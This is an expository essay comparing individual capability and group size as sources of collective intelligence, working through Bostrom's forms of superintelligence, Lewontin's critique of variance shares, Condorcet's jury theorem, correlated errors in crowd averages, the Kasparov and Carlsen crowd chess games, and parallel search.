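# Individual capability and network size as sources of collective intelligence

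## What capability and network size mean, and how their contributions can be compared

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, form judgments or build knowledge through its members' combined work. Juries, firms, scientific fields, ant colonies and groups of AI programs that exchange messages all have it to different degrees. It can increase when members become more capable, when more members join, or when the connections between them improve.

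All three causes appear in the opening pages of *Superintelligence*, a book on machine intelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). He writes that fairly small changes in the brain gave our ancestors a great leap in cognitive ability. Later, after the adoption of agriculture, "More people meant more ideas", and denser settlement let ideas spread and let some people specialise. This account is plausible, but we need a few definitions before it is clear what it means to ask how much of human success is due to better brains and how much to there being more of them.

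A *node* is one member of a collective, either a person or a running AI agent (a copy of an AI model working on a task, with its own working context). *Capability* is how well a node performs a stated kind of task alone, with stated tools, knowledge and time. The definition includes these conditions because the same chemist can do more with a laboratory and a month than with a pencil and an hour. *Network size*, written N, is the number of nodes that contribute to the joint result. *Network structure* describes which nodes exchange information with each other, how often and how reliably.

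Structure needs a separate term because it can change while the members and their number stay the same. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists his examples of how networks of people become more capable. These include better communication channels and better mechanisms for pooling information, neither of which requires adding people or making them smarter.

Some writers define "collective intelligence" more broadly than others. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines it as a distributed intelligence that emerges when groups coordinate in real time to bring together dispersed knowledge. The average of a thousand independent guesses by people who never meet would hardly qualify under that definition. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) also distinguishes collaborating groups from the "wisdom of crowds", but uses the term for both. The broader definition is better for comparing individual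 capability with network size, because collaborating groups and crowds both turn individual work into a joint result. Under either definition, the intelligence belongs to the group. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) separates it from social intelligence, an individual's ability to deal with others, but adds that groups of more socially able agents do better. Social ability is therefore hard to classify, because it is an individual trait that a test taken alone may not detect.

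### Better than whom?

How intelligent a group looks depends on what we compare it with. The lowest standard is its average member, which a group could beat just by finding its ablest member and letting that person answer. Beating the best member is harder, especially if we identify that member only after seeing everyone's answers, because the top answer may reflect luck as well as skill. The third standard is solving a problem that no member can solve alone.

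The third one, which sounds the most impressive, depends heavily on how we state the problem. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives two examples of a task beyond any one member: ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any person in it. The therapists pass only because the task has a deadline, since one therapist could see all the patients if she had ten times as long. The hospital passes because its staff have different skills, and extra time would help a surgeon do a radiologist's job only if she spent it learning radiology.

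A 1932 experiment by Shaw, summarised by AI Impacts, shows why it helps to separate whether a group outperforms a typical individual from whether it can do what none of its members could. Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning problems and word tasks. On the problems that anyone solved, the groups did much better, mostly because they succeeded far more often. No individual or group solved the last two problems. The study is therefore good evidence that a group beats a typical individual, but those two problems provide no example of a group doing what its members could not.

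### Why neither factor has a share of its own

Suppose N = 20 people each receive a different problem, and each has a chance p = 0.2 of solving it. The expected number of solutions is p × N = 4. Doubling everyone's chance of success raises this to 8, as does doubling the number of people and giving each newcomer a different problem. Doing both raises it to 16.

How much of the gain of 12 came from capability depends on which change came first. Capability added 4 if the training came first and 8 if the hiring came first, and size added the rest. Nothing in the finished result favours one order over the other. Four of the twelve extra solutions exist only because the newcomers are also better trained, so they can't be credited to either change alone.

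In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin was criticizing the habit of attributing part of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment, but his argument applies to any causes that work through each other.

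We can still describe the fourfold rise in output as two doublings, one from each factor. This describes proportional growth well, but it works here because output in the example is a pure product of the two factors, and in most groups it isn't. It also doesn't determine how many of the sixteen solutions are due to capability.

Whether capability or network size matters more depends on the unit of change, the starting point and how far each can still rise. In the toy example, a one per cent rise in p always adds the same amount as a one per cent rise in N. The effects of one extra person and one extra percentage point of success, however, depend on the starting point. With 20 people at p = 0.2, each change adds 0.2 of a solution. With 200 people, the extra person still adds 0.2, while the extra percentage point adds 2. Capability also has a ceiling in this example because p cannot exceed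 1. Raising it from 0.2 can multiply output by five at most, and raising it from 0.8 by only 1.25.

How the contributions of individual capability and network size compare depends most of all on the task. In *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, Katja Grace considers someone looking for a fact on the internet. She argues that a person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The ten people would compare much better if the task were to find ten unrelated facts. Experimental results are consistent with this. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) describes experiments on how individual intelligence, the number of agents, their communication and the complexity of the environment affect groups of artificial agents, with each group scored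 by its mean reward over a set of tests. The factors affected the scores both individually and in combination, and not in any simple way.

### Variance explained is not the gain from a change

Much research on groups instead involves measuring many groups and estimating what share of the variation in their results is associated with variation in some factor. This share is called the *variance explained*. People often mistake it for the factor's importance.

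Two hypothetical surveys cover teams that work exactly like the one above. Each survey includes every combination of the listed values equally often, and we use expected results to exclude luck.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Members per team | 10 or 30 | 19 or 21 |
| Each member's chance of success | 0.19 or 0.21 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Problems solved | 1.9, 2.1, 5.7 or 6.3 | 1.9, 2.1, 5.7 or 6.3 |
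| Variance explained by size | 98.8% | 1.0% |
| Variance explained by capability | 1.0% | 98.8% |
| Variance explained by their interaction | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gain from doubling the size of an average team | 4 problems | 4 problems |
| Gain from doubling the capability of an average team | 4 problems | 4 problems |

The two surveys have the same outputs and the same law connecting the factors to them. They differ only in which factor happened to vary, but a reader of the first would conclude that output depends almost entirely on size, and a reader of the second that it depends almost entirely on capability. Lewontin's general point is that a factor may explain little variance either because it has little effect or because the population hardly differs in it, and the analysis can't show which.

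In these teams capability and size affect output only by multiplying each other, yet the interaction row shows just a fifth of one per cent. Lewontin warns against inferring from such a figure that the factors simply add up, because over a narrow range the usual analysis badly understates how much causes interact over the whole range. He also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total. If every team in the first survey were trained up to 0.21, so that capability no longer varied, the variance in output would rise from 4.05 to 4.41, because team size makes more difference to output when members are more capable.

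The distinction bears on one of the best-known claims about groups, that a general factor of group performance correlates only weakly with the members' intelligence. Even if the claim is right, it concerns differences among the groups that the researchers tested, so we can't infer from it what would happen if every member became much more capable.

Lewontin wanted to replace shares with a table that gives the outcome for each combination of causes, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. For groups, the table would give the result for each combination of capability, size and structure. Filling in such a table takes a lot of work, but no survey of existing groups can replace it.

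### The exchange rate

We can use such a table, or part of one, to find the *exchange rate*, which is the number of extra nodes that give the same gain as a stated rise in each node's capability. We use this measure for comparisons from here on. In the example, raising everyone's chance of success p by Δp adds N × Δp solutions, and adding m people adds m × p, so the two gains are equal when m = N × Δp / p. With 20 people at p = 0.2, raising p by one percentage point adds as much as one extra person. With 200 people at the same p, it adds as much as ten extra people, and with 20 people at p = 0.8, it adds as much as a quarter of a person.

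Choosing between training and hiring requires knowing their costs as well as the exchange rate between capability and network size. The rate gives the number of additional people who would contribute as much as a training course. If the course costs less than hiring those people, training is the better choice; otherwise, hiring is.

Sometimes there is no exchange rate between capability and size. If p is zero, then p × N is zero however large N becomes, so no number of new members can match even a small rise in ability. Structure can also make extra members useless. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), the efficient number of AI agents was one when they debated in free text, whether their errors were strongly or weakly correlated. With a structured blackboard, a shared space where agents post their results, larger groups were worthwhile if the agents tended to make different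 mistakes. A hybrid scheme raised the efficient number to between five and ten. An exchange rate therefore needs a stated structure as well as a stated task and starting point.

The comparison also needs a stated test of capability. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur effects with measurable factors. For groups, this problem mainly affects capability. We can count members directly, but we infer their ability from their performance, and a ten-point rise on one test may have little relation to a ten-point rise on another.

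### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book contains an early version of the contrast between ability and numbers, in a chapter on the forms that superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) might take. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his example of a mind that runs a million times faster and completes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

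Speed and quality are both kinds of capability as defined above, since capability is performance within a stated time. The collective form covers both size and structure. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, one can improve such a system by adding intellects or organising them better.

One reason to think that some tasks require more capable individuals rather than more of them comes from Bostrom's account of collectives, set out in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence: Collective Superintelligence*. In this account, collectives do well on problems that people can break into parts, pursue in parallel and verify independently. For example, engineers can work on separate components of a space shuttle, and staff can run separate branches of a hamburger chain. Adding people therefore helps much less when each part of a problem depends on all the others, or when nobody can check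 a part until the whole is finished.

The other reason is an analogy. Humans can do intellectual work that other animals can't, and people with certain cognitive abilities can do things that people without them can't. On this view, making a troop of chimpanzees bigger would not bring it closer to doing algebra. Bostrom also cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that human achievement depends substantially on brain architecture, not only on membership in a giant collective.

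The argument from divisible tasks seems stronger because it identifies tasks where adding individuals should help little, which makes it testable. The analogy shows that gaps in quality exist between species, but not how much of a smaller gap, such as that between a good mathematician and a great one, adding individuals could close. The hunter-gatherers are also an imperfect test, since even an isolated band inherits techniques from earlier generations.

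Grace also argues against numbers by comparing them with speed. Collective work requires a divisible task, usually needs more communication, and can't finish a single unit of work as fast, so a comparably fast single mind should do at least as well at anything a collective can do. She raises one counterexample, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but doubts that it counts because one fast system could use varied approaches at different times. That reply works only if the single system can vary its approach, because speed doesn't help a mind that keeps making the same mistake.

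Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each does well as it stands, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually bring about the others. A large enough collective of ordinary researchers might build a mind of higher quality, which could then solve problems the collective could not solve directly. How far adding people can substitute for quality therefore depends on whether there is enough time to build such a mind.

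A comment under Grace's guide objects to Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence. Superintelligence ordinarily means greatly outperforming a human, the commenter says, but for collectives Bostrom seems to mean greatly outperforming the collectives that already exist. That threshold rises whenever institutions improve. Another reader answers that present-day humanity is clearly superintelligent relative to one person, and that Bostrom is more interested in something that could outperform all of humanity. Both readers are right about the case they have in mind, but they are using different standards of comparison.

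## Pooling judgments by voting and averaging

The simplest way to combine many people's judgments is to ask everyone the same question and count or average the answers. Nobody has to divide up the task or talk to anyone else, so this takes almost no coordination. We can also calculate how many more people are needed to make up for a given drop in individual capability, at least under stated assumptions.

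### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote, as a jury does between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two assumptions in modern form. The first is that every voter has the same chance p of being right, and p is more than one half. The second is that the voters are independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters N and approaches certainty.

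For an odd number of voters, which rules out ties, the chance of a correct majority is

M(N) = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where j is the number of voters who are right and C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of N. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so their majority is right with probability 0.648. Five such voters reach 0.683, and 17 reach 0.801. Seventeen people who are right 60% of the time therefore match one person who is right 80% of the time.

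That number depends heavily on how good the voters are.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Independent voters needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 70% | 5 |
| 65% | 7 |
| 60% | 17 |
| 55% | about 70 |
| 51% | about 1,770 |

When voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, halving their margin over 50% quadruples the number needed for the same majority accuracy. If training raised each of the 17 voters from 60% to 65%, their majority would be right 90% of the time. Matching that without training would take 41 voters, so the five-point gain in individual accuracy has the same effect as adding 24 people.

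To see why numbers help, suppose two more voters join an odd-sized group. They change the outcome only if the existing vote is as close as it can be. Either the correct side is one vote behind and both newcomers are right, or it is one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gain in accuracy:

C(N, (N + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

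Every factor here is positive except possibly the last, which is negative when p is below one half. Adding two voters then makes the group less accurate, so the most accurate group is a single voter. For example, if each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 35% of the time and a majority of 17 only 20% of the time. When p is exactly one half, adding voters changes nothing.

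Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally able, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes differences in ability as the main threat to the idea that bigger groups are more reliable. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time forms a committee with two people who are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 74.4% of the time, because the two can outvote her. The committee doesn't become more accurate than the expert alone until twelve of these less able members have joined. Giving her vote more weight would avoid this loss, but someone has to know who the expert is. For independent voters, the best weight is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. This gives her about 3.4 times the weight of each of the others, and adding members then can't make the group less accurate.

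### When voters are wrong together

Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness is lying, many of them will be misled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts, shared methods, and conditions such as noise or heat in the room as causes of correlated votes. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove these common causes.

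One way to defend the theorem is to consider only cases with the same evidence and circumstances, which makes it more plausible that the remaining differences between voters are independent. But Condorcet's conclusion then requires the implausible assumption that every voter is right more than half the time whatever the evidence, even when it is misleading.

The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem, which allows the voters' chance of being right to vary from question to question. This chance must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin, so it must be 60% at least as often as it is 40%. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below certainty, at the probability that the evidence favours the right answer plus half the probability that it favours neither.

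Without the requirement about margins, the best group can be quite small. Suppose that 60% of a committee's questions are easy, and each member gets these right 80% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each member gets them right only 40% of the time. One member answers 64% of the questions correctly, and a majority of three answers 67.8% correctly. Accuracy peaks at 69.6% with seven members. It falls to about 61% with 101 members and approaches 60% as the committee grows further, which is worse than one member.

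This happens because the seven members already answer nearly all the easy questions correctly, so adding members helps little on those and keeps making the group more confidently wrong on the misleading ones. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis to study mixtures of this kind. They found that moderate-sized groups often do best when members are further above chance on easy tasks than below it on hard ones. The study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), includes elections with surprising outcomes as an example of a hard task. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, the best size is likely around five to seven randomly selected members.

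I wouldn't treat five to seven as a rule, because the best size depends on the mixture of questions. If only 5% of the questions in the example above were misleading, the best committee would have 19 members. Real committees are often small. Galesic (2017) lists central bank boards of 5 to 12 people and juries of 6 to 15. These sizes fit the theory, but committees have other reasons to stay small, such as the difficulty of discussion among a hundred people.

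Couzin and Kao got a similar result from models of animals choosing between two options, such as two food sources. National Geographic reports that small groups did better than individuals, but larger groups did no better than small ones. Some of the animals' cues were correlated, so many members received the same misleading signal. In a large group, a cue that everyone shares can outweigh the members' independent information. In a small group, votes based on independent information sometimes form the majority by chance.

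### Averaging numerical estimates

Numerical estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, so averaging them can cancel some of the error. Suppose four people guess 90, 100, 110 and 120 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 0, 100 and 400, which average 150. The difference of 125 is the crowd's *diversity*, the average squared distance between the individual guesses and their average.

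This relation holds for every crowd:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

We can prove this by splitting each person's error into the difference between their guess and the crowd's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. We then square the sum of the two parts and average over the crowd. The cross term vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero.

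It follows that a crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. This is a weak standard, because it holds however poor the members' judgments are. The crowd in the example did not beat its best member, who was exactly right. Adding diversity can also make a crowd less accurate. If a fifth person joins and guesses 180, diversity rises from 125 to 1,000, but the average individual squared error rises from 150 to 1,400, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 400.

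What numbers can do depends on which kind of error the members make. Suppose that everyone's estimate contains the same bias b, plus an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average is then

b² + σ²/N.

Averaging the independent estimates of a hundred people cuts the variance to one hundredth of a single person's, but doesn't reduce the bias they share. If everybody underestimates the cost of building a railway by a third, the average will also be a third too low, however many people are asked.

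The most famous example of a successful average had almost no bias. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed a competition at an English livestock show in which people guessed how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the published weight of 1,198 pounds (Futility Closet, *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, 2014). Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess was exactly right.

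The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so their average squared error was roughly 3,800, and diversity cancelled all of it. If the guesses were independent, random error alone would typically move the mean by about 2 pounds. The exact result therefore involved a little luck, but the crowd clearly had very little shared bias.

The crowd was also well informed. Briggs, in *Vox Populi vs. Experts*, quotes Galton's remark that butchers and farmers were among the competitors, and that the sixpenny fee deterred practical jokes. Briggs objects that a group of people who know nothing about a subject is as ignorant as any one of them. He is right, because their guesses have no reason to centre on the truth, and averaging only locates the centre of those guesses more precisely. The ox contest shows how well averaging works when shared bias is small, but we can't learn from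 one contest how often that is the case. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* refers to dozens of later studies that document the effect, with successful uses ranging from identifying phishing websites to predicting sports results.

### The effective number of members

Most crowds are between independence and complete agreement. People read the same newspapers and learn the same methods, AI agents may run the same model, and people who hear each other's estimates may move towards them. We can measure this dependence by rho, the correlation between two members' errors.

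Suppose that every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation rho. The variance of the sum of N errors contains N terms of σ², one for each member, and N(N − 1) terms of rho × σ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (N − 1) × rho] / N.

An average of n independent members would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the crowd's *effective number*, the number of independent members who would do as well:

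effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × rho).

As N grows, this approaches 1/rho and never exceeds it.

| Members | rho = 0 | rho = 0.01 | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

A correlation (rho) of only 0.1 limits a crowd of any size to the value of ten independent members. The first ten people already provide more than half of that value.

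Correlated errors limit how far adding people can substitute for improving individual accuracy. When people's errors are independent, halving everyone's typical error improves the average as much as quadrupling the number of people. But if ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, adding even an unlimited number of similar people would reduce the typical error of their average by only 27%. Training that reduced everyone's typical error by 30% without making their errors more alike would therefore help more than adding any number of people.

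That last condition matters because training often makes people more alike. A course that teaches everyone the same method might reduce σ² but increase rho, and in a large enough crowd the increase in rho could outweigh the reduction in σ². The formula also covers only errors that vary around an average, so it leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. Galesic therefore divides the total error of a crowd's estimate into bias, variance, covariance, and a part that no crowd can remove.

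### Why votes need more than the effective number

The same ceiling applies to the share of votes that go to the right answer, because that share is an average. A majority decision depends on whether the share exceeds one half, and the average correlation between pairs of voters doesn't determine how often it does. So if rho is 0.1 and each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a huge electorate may be more or less accurate than that of ten independent voters, which is right about 74% of the time.

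In each of the three electorates below, voters are right 60% of the time overall, and any two votes have a correlation of 0.1. Within a single question, the votes are independent.

| Voter's chance of being right on different questions | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| 75.5% on half, 44.5% on half | 50% |
| 65.2% on nine tenths, 13.5% on one tenth | 90% |
| 91.0% on one fifth, 52.3% on four fifths | 100% |

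In the first electorate, each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on half the questions, so a majority vote among many people is almost certain to get those questions wrong. In the second, voters are much more likely to be wrong than right, but only on a few questions. In the third, voters are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so with enough votes the majority gets them all right, although this may take thousands of votes on questions where voters are barely better than a coin toss.

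In votes, as in averages, people who make the same mistakes are worth fewer than their number suggests. But the ceiling of 1/rho doesn't apply to votes. To predict how a large vote will turn out, we need to know how often most voters are wrong at the same time, and we can't work that out from their average ability and correlation.

### Choosing a few good judges

If a large crowd is only as accurate as a few independent people, a small group of better judges may beat it. Suppose we can average 50 people or only the best five. With independent errors, the five match the 50 only if their typical individual error is less than a third as large. If rho is 0.3 in both groups, however, the 50 are equivalent to 3.2 independent members and the five to 2.3, so the five need a typical individual error only about 16% smaller. Correlation makes selection more worthwhile because the other 45 people add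 little accuracy.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this strategy in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 existing sets of judgments. They found that averaging the judgments of five knowledgeable people gave accurate results across a wide range of conditions. The strategy needs some way to rank the judges. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a summary of advice from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, where Soll and Larrick work, includes the same condition.

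Averaging the top five judges has two advantages over relying on the single best. Past performance is partly luck, so the top-ranked person may not be the best judge. Averaging five people's judgments also cancels much of their random error. With rho at 0.3, the variance of their average is 56% lower than that of one equally good judge. Mannes and colleagues' results are strong evidence that we don't have to choose between one expert and everybody. But a ranking is least useful when all the candidates share the same bias, because the best of them has it too.

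From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency and tested ways of making forecasters better. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the researchers scored these by their squared distance from the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes three interventions from the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability and some to teams whose members could share information. After the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams.

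All three groups forecast more accurately. Chang and colleagues (2016) later analyzed four years of data and found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 11%. The evidence for training and teaming is good because the researchers assigned people at random. The success of the elite teams is harder to interpret because it reflects both the members' own ability and whatever they gained from working with other excellent forecasters.

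The tournament didn't compare crowds of different sizes, so it doesn't show how many extra forecasters would match the effect of training. A hypothetical example gives a rough idea of how large that number could be. Suppose the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, and training reduces everyone's error variance by 10% without changing the correlation. Their average would then be more accurate than that of an unlimited crowd of untrained forecasters. This is only an illustration, because forecasting scores also include the unpredictability of the events, but an hour of training takes little effort compared with recruiting even a hundred more people.

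### One chess champion against a voting crowd

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began an online game against "the World", a team anyone could join. Each side had about a day per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, more than 5,000 people typically voted on each move, and about 50,000 took part over the whole game.

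Kasparov found the game extraordinarily difficult, even though all his opponents were weaker than he was, most of them far weaker. Part of the reason is that voting removes scattered mistakes. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, which did the team no harm. A reader of Nielsen's essay gives an example in which half the voters choose at random among the roughly 30 possible moves in a position, and the other half split their votes between two sensible moves. Each foolish move then gets less than 2% of the vote, and a sensible one wins.

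But the World team did much more than vote, as *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, recommended moves. Grandmasters contributed analysis, and team members used chess programs and databases of solved endgames. Between 90% and 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest used a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people did much of the regular analysis.

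The coach Irina Krush connected this core to the voters. She collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from stronger players, and built a public tree of possible moves and replies so that people didn't keep analysing the same lines. The World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov could read his opponents' debate and had his own assistants and chess program. So the game was between two small, well-organised groups, with several thousand people voting on one side.

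Because the World relied on Krush, it also shared her errors. On move 54 it followed her in advancing a pawn, and the position became theoretically lost. Later analysis indicated that a queen move suggested by another coach would have kept the draw. The vote could be manipulated too. Team members suspected ballot stuffing on move 51, and one of them then showed that he could produce 5% of the vote on his own.

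In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game on Chess.com and drew. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine registered players voted on a typical move. The crowd had five coaches and a forum that received more than 30,000 comments. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely much on memorised openings.

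Magnus Carlsen's opponents, who chose their moves by vote, nearly lost a piece on move five. The tempting bishop move that would have lost it got 35% of the vote, only 700 votes fewer than the move they chose. According to *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, the bishop move led until a big effort at discussion changed people's minds. Many voters had seen the same apparent opportunity and missed the same reply, so their mistakes fell on one move instead of scattering over 30. Discussion corrected the error, which adding more voters with the same blind spot would not have done.

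The two results do not establish that 143,000 people can match a champion and 50,000 cannot. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a crowd of around 70,000 in 2024, but Anand is a different player from Carlsen. Chess programs are also now far stronger than any human, so even a few voters who secretly used one and shared its suggestions could have changed the outcome. The way a crowd is organized may explain more than its size. Before the Kasparov game, the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd, and Nielsen attributes the later crowd's better performance to its much better coordination. This is plausible because so much of the analysis passed through Krush, but two games against different champions are weak evidence.

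## Searching for a solution in parallel

Wrong answers do much less harm in a search than in a vote, where each one counts against the right answer. If a hundred people try to guess the combination of a lock, one correct guess opens it for everybody, and the wrong guesses waste only the effort that went into them. Testing compounds for a new drug and looking for a bug in a program are often like this.

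### When one success is enough

Suppose N people work separately on the same problem, and each has a chance p of solving it. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each person independently succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of three people succeeds 78.4% of the time. A majority vote among the same three people would be right only 35% of the time.

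When successes are rare, doubling p helps about as much as doubling N. If a hundred searchers each have p = 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. Doubling p raises this to 18.143%, and doubling N raises it to 18.135%, so doubling p has the same effect as adding 100.1 searchers. Doubling p always helps more because 1 − 2p is less than (1 − p)², and the advantage grows with p. For people who each succeed 40% of the time, doubling p to 80% helps more than tripling their number.

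| Each searcher's chance of success | Searchers needed for a 90% chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

The last row applies when a problem requires a concept that nobody in the group has or can work out. That may be why nobody solved the last two problems in Shaw's experiment. If so, groups of four hundred would have failed too.

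An average success rate can hide problems that searchers have no chance of solving. Suppose that searchers have a 20% chance on half the problems they face and no chance on the other half. Their average p is 10%, so from the table we would expect 22 of them to solve 90% of the problems. They would actually solve just under 50%, and adding more searchers could not raise this above 50%. The same limit applies to repeated sampling, in which one AI model attempts a problem many times.

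### Somebody has to recognise the answer

Unlike a lock, most problems don't show at once whether a guess is right. But the formula counts the group as successful whenever somebody finds the right answer, even if the group then chooses a different one. Psychologists use *demonstrability* to mean how easily someone who has the right answer can prove it to others. *The more the merrier?* studied nominal groups, whose members work separately before someone combines their answers, and found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate.

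Poor recognition can lead a group to choose a wrong proposal even when it has found a right one. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is right, and a checker passes every right proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. About ten wrong proposals then pass for each right one. If the group picks at random among the proposals that pass, it is right only 9% of the time. Adding searchers can't raise this figure because they bring in right and wrong proposals in the same proportion as before.

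Doubling p would raise the probability that an accepted answer is correct to 17%, while reducing the checker's error rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 91%. So p and N are interchangeable only when the group can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Otherwise, a better checker may help more than any number of searchers.

### Finding the best of N results

Many problems have no single right answer. Any competent engineer can design a bridge that stands up, but some designs are cheaper or last longer, and a group that collects N designs wants the best of them. If the quality of the results follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best is

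N × ∫ x × f(x) × F(x)^(N − 1) dx,

where f(x) is the density of the distribution at quality x and F(x) is the chance that a result is no better than x. The integral runs over all values of x, which we measure in standard deviations from the mean.

| Number of results | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Increase in N that matches a rise of one standard deviation in the mean |
|---|---|---|
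| 10 | 1.54 | 11 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 26 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about 50 times |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 94 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | about 250 times |

If training raises everyone's average by one standard deviation, it raises the expected best result by one standard deviation too, whatever the size of the group. Achieving the same gain through numbers alone takes about a hundredfold increase when starting from 10,000 results, but only an elevenfold increase when starting from ten. The required multiple keeps rising with group size because each further gain requires a result from a thinner part of the tail.

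These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. In an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceptional results falls off more slowly, raising everyone's capability by one standard deviation is equivalent to having only 2.7 times as many searchers, for any large N. With a still fatter tail, where the chance of a result better than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, a group of 10,000 needs just 9% more members to match a one-standard-deviation rise in everyone's capability.

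That last comparison assumes that training adds the same amount to every result. If training doubled the quality of each result instead, the same group would have to become eight times larger to achieve the same gain. The comparison therefore depends on how much training improves exceptional results, not just on the average gain. Data on ordinary results may not help much either. In a normal distribution, fewer than one result in a million is as good as the expected best of a million, and a distribution that looks normal among a few hundred people may be quite different at that extreme.

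Adding searchers also helps less here when the group judges results imperfectly. If the correlation between a result's true quality and the group's estimate of it is 0.5, selecting the apparent best achieves only half the gain in the table, because some of the results that look outstanding are overrated. With 10,000 normally distributed results, matching a one-standard-deviation increase in capability would then take over 20,000 times as many searchers, instead of 94 times as many.

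### Hong and Page's random teams

So far the searchers have worked separately. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page studied teams whose members build on each other's results. They found that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers can do better than a team of the pool's best individuals.

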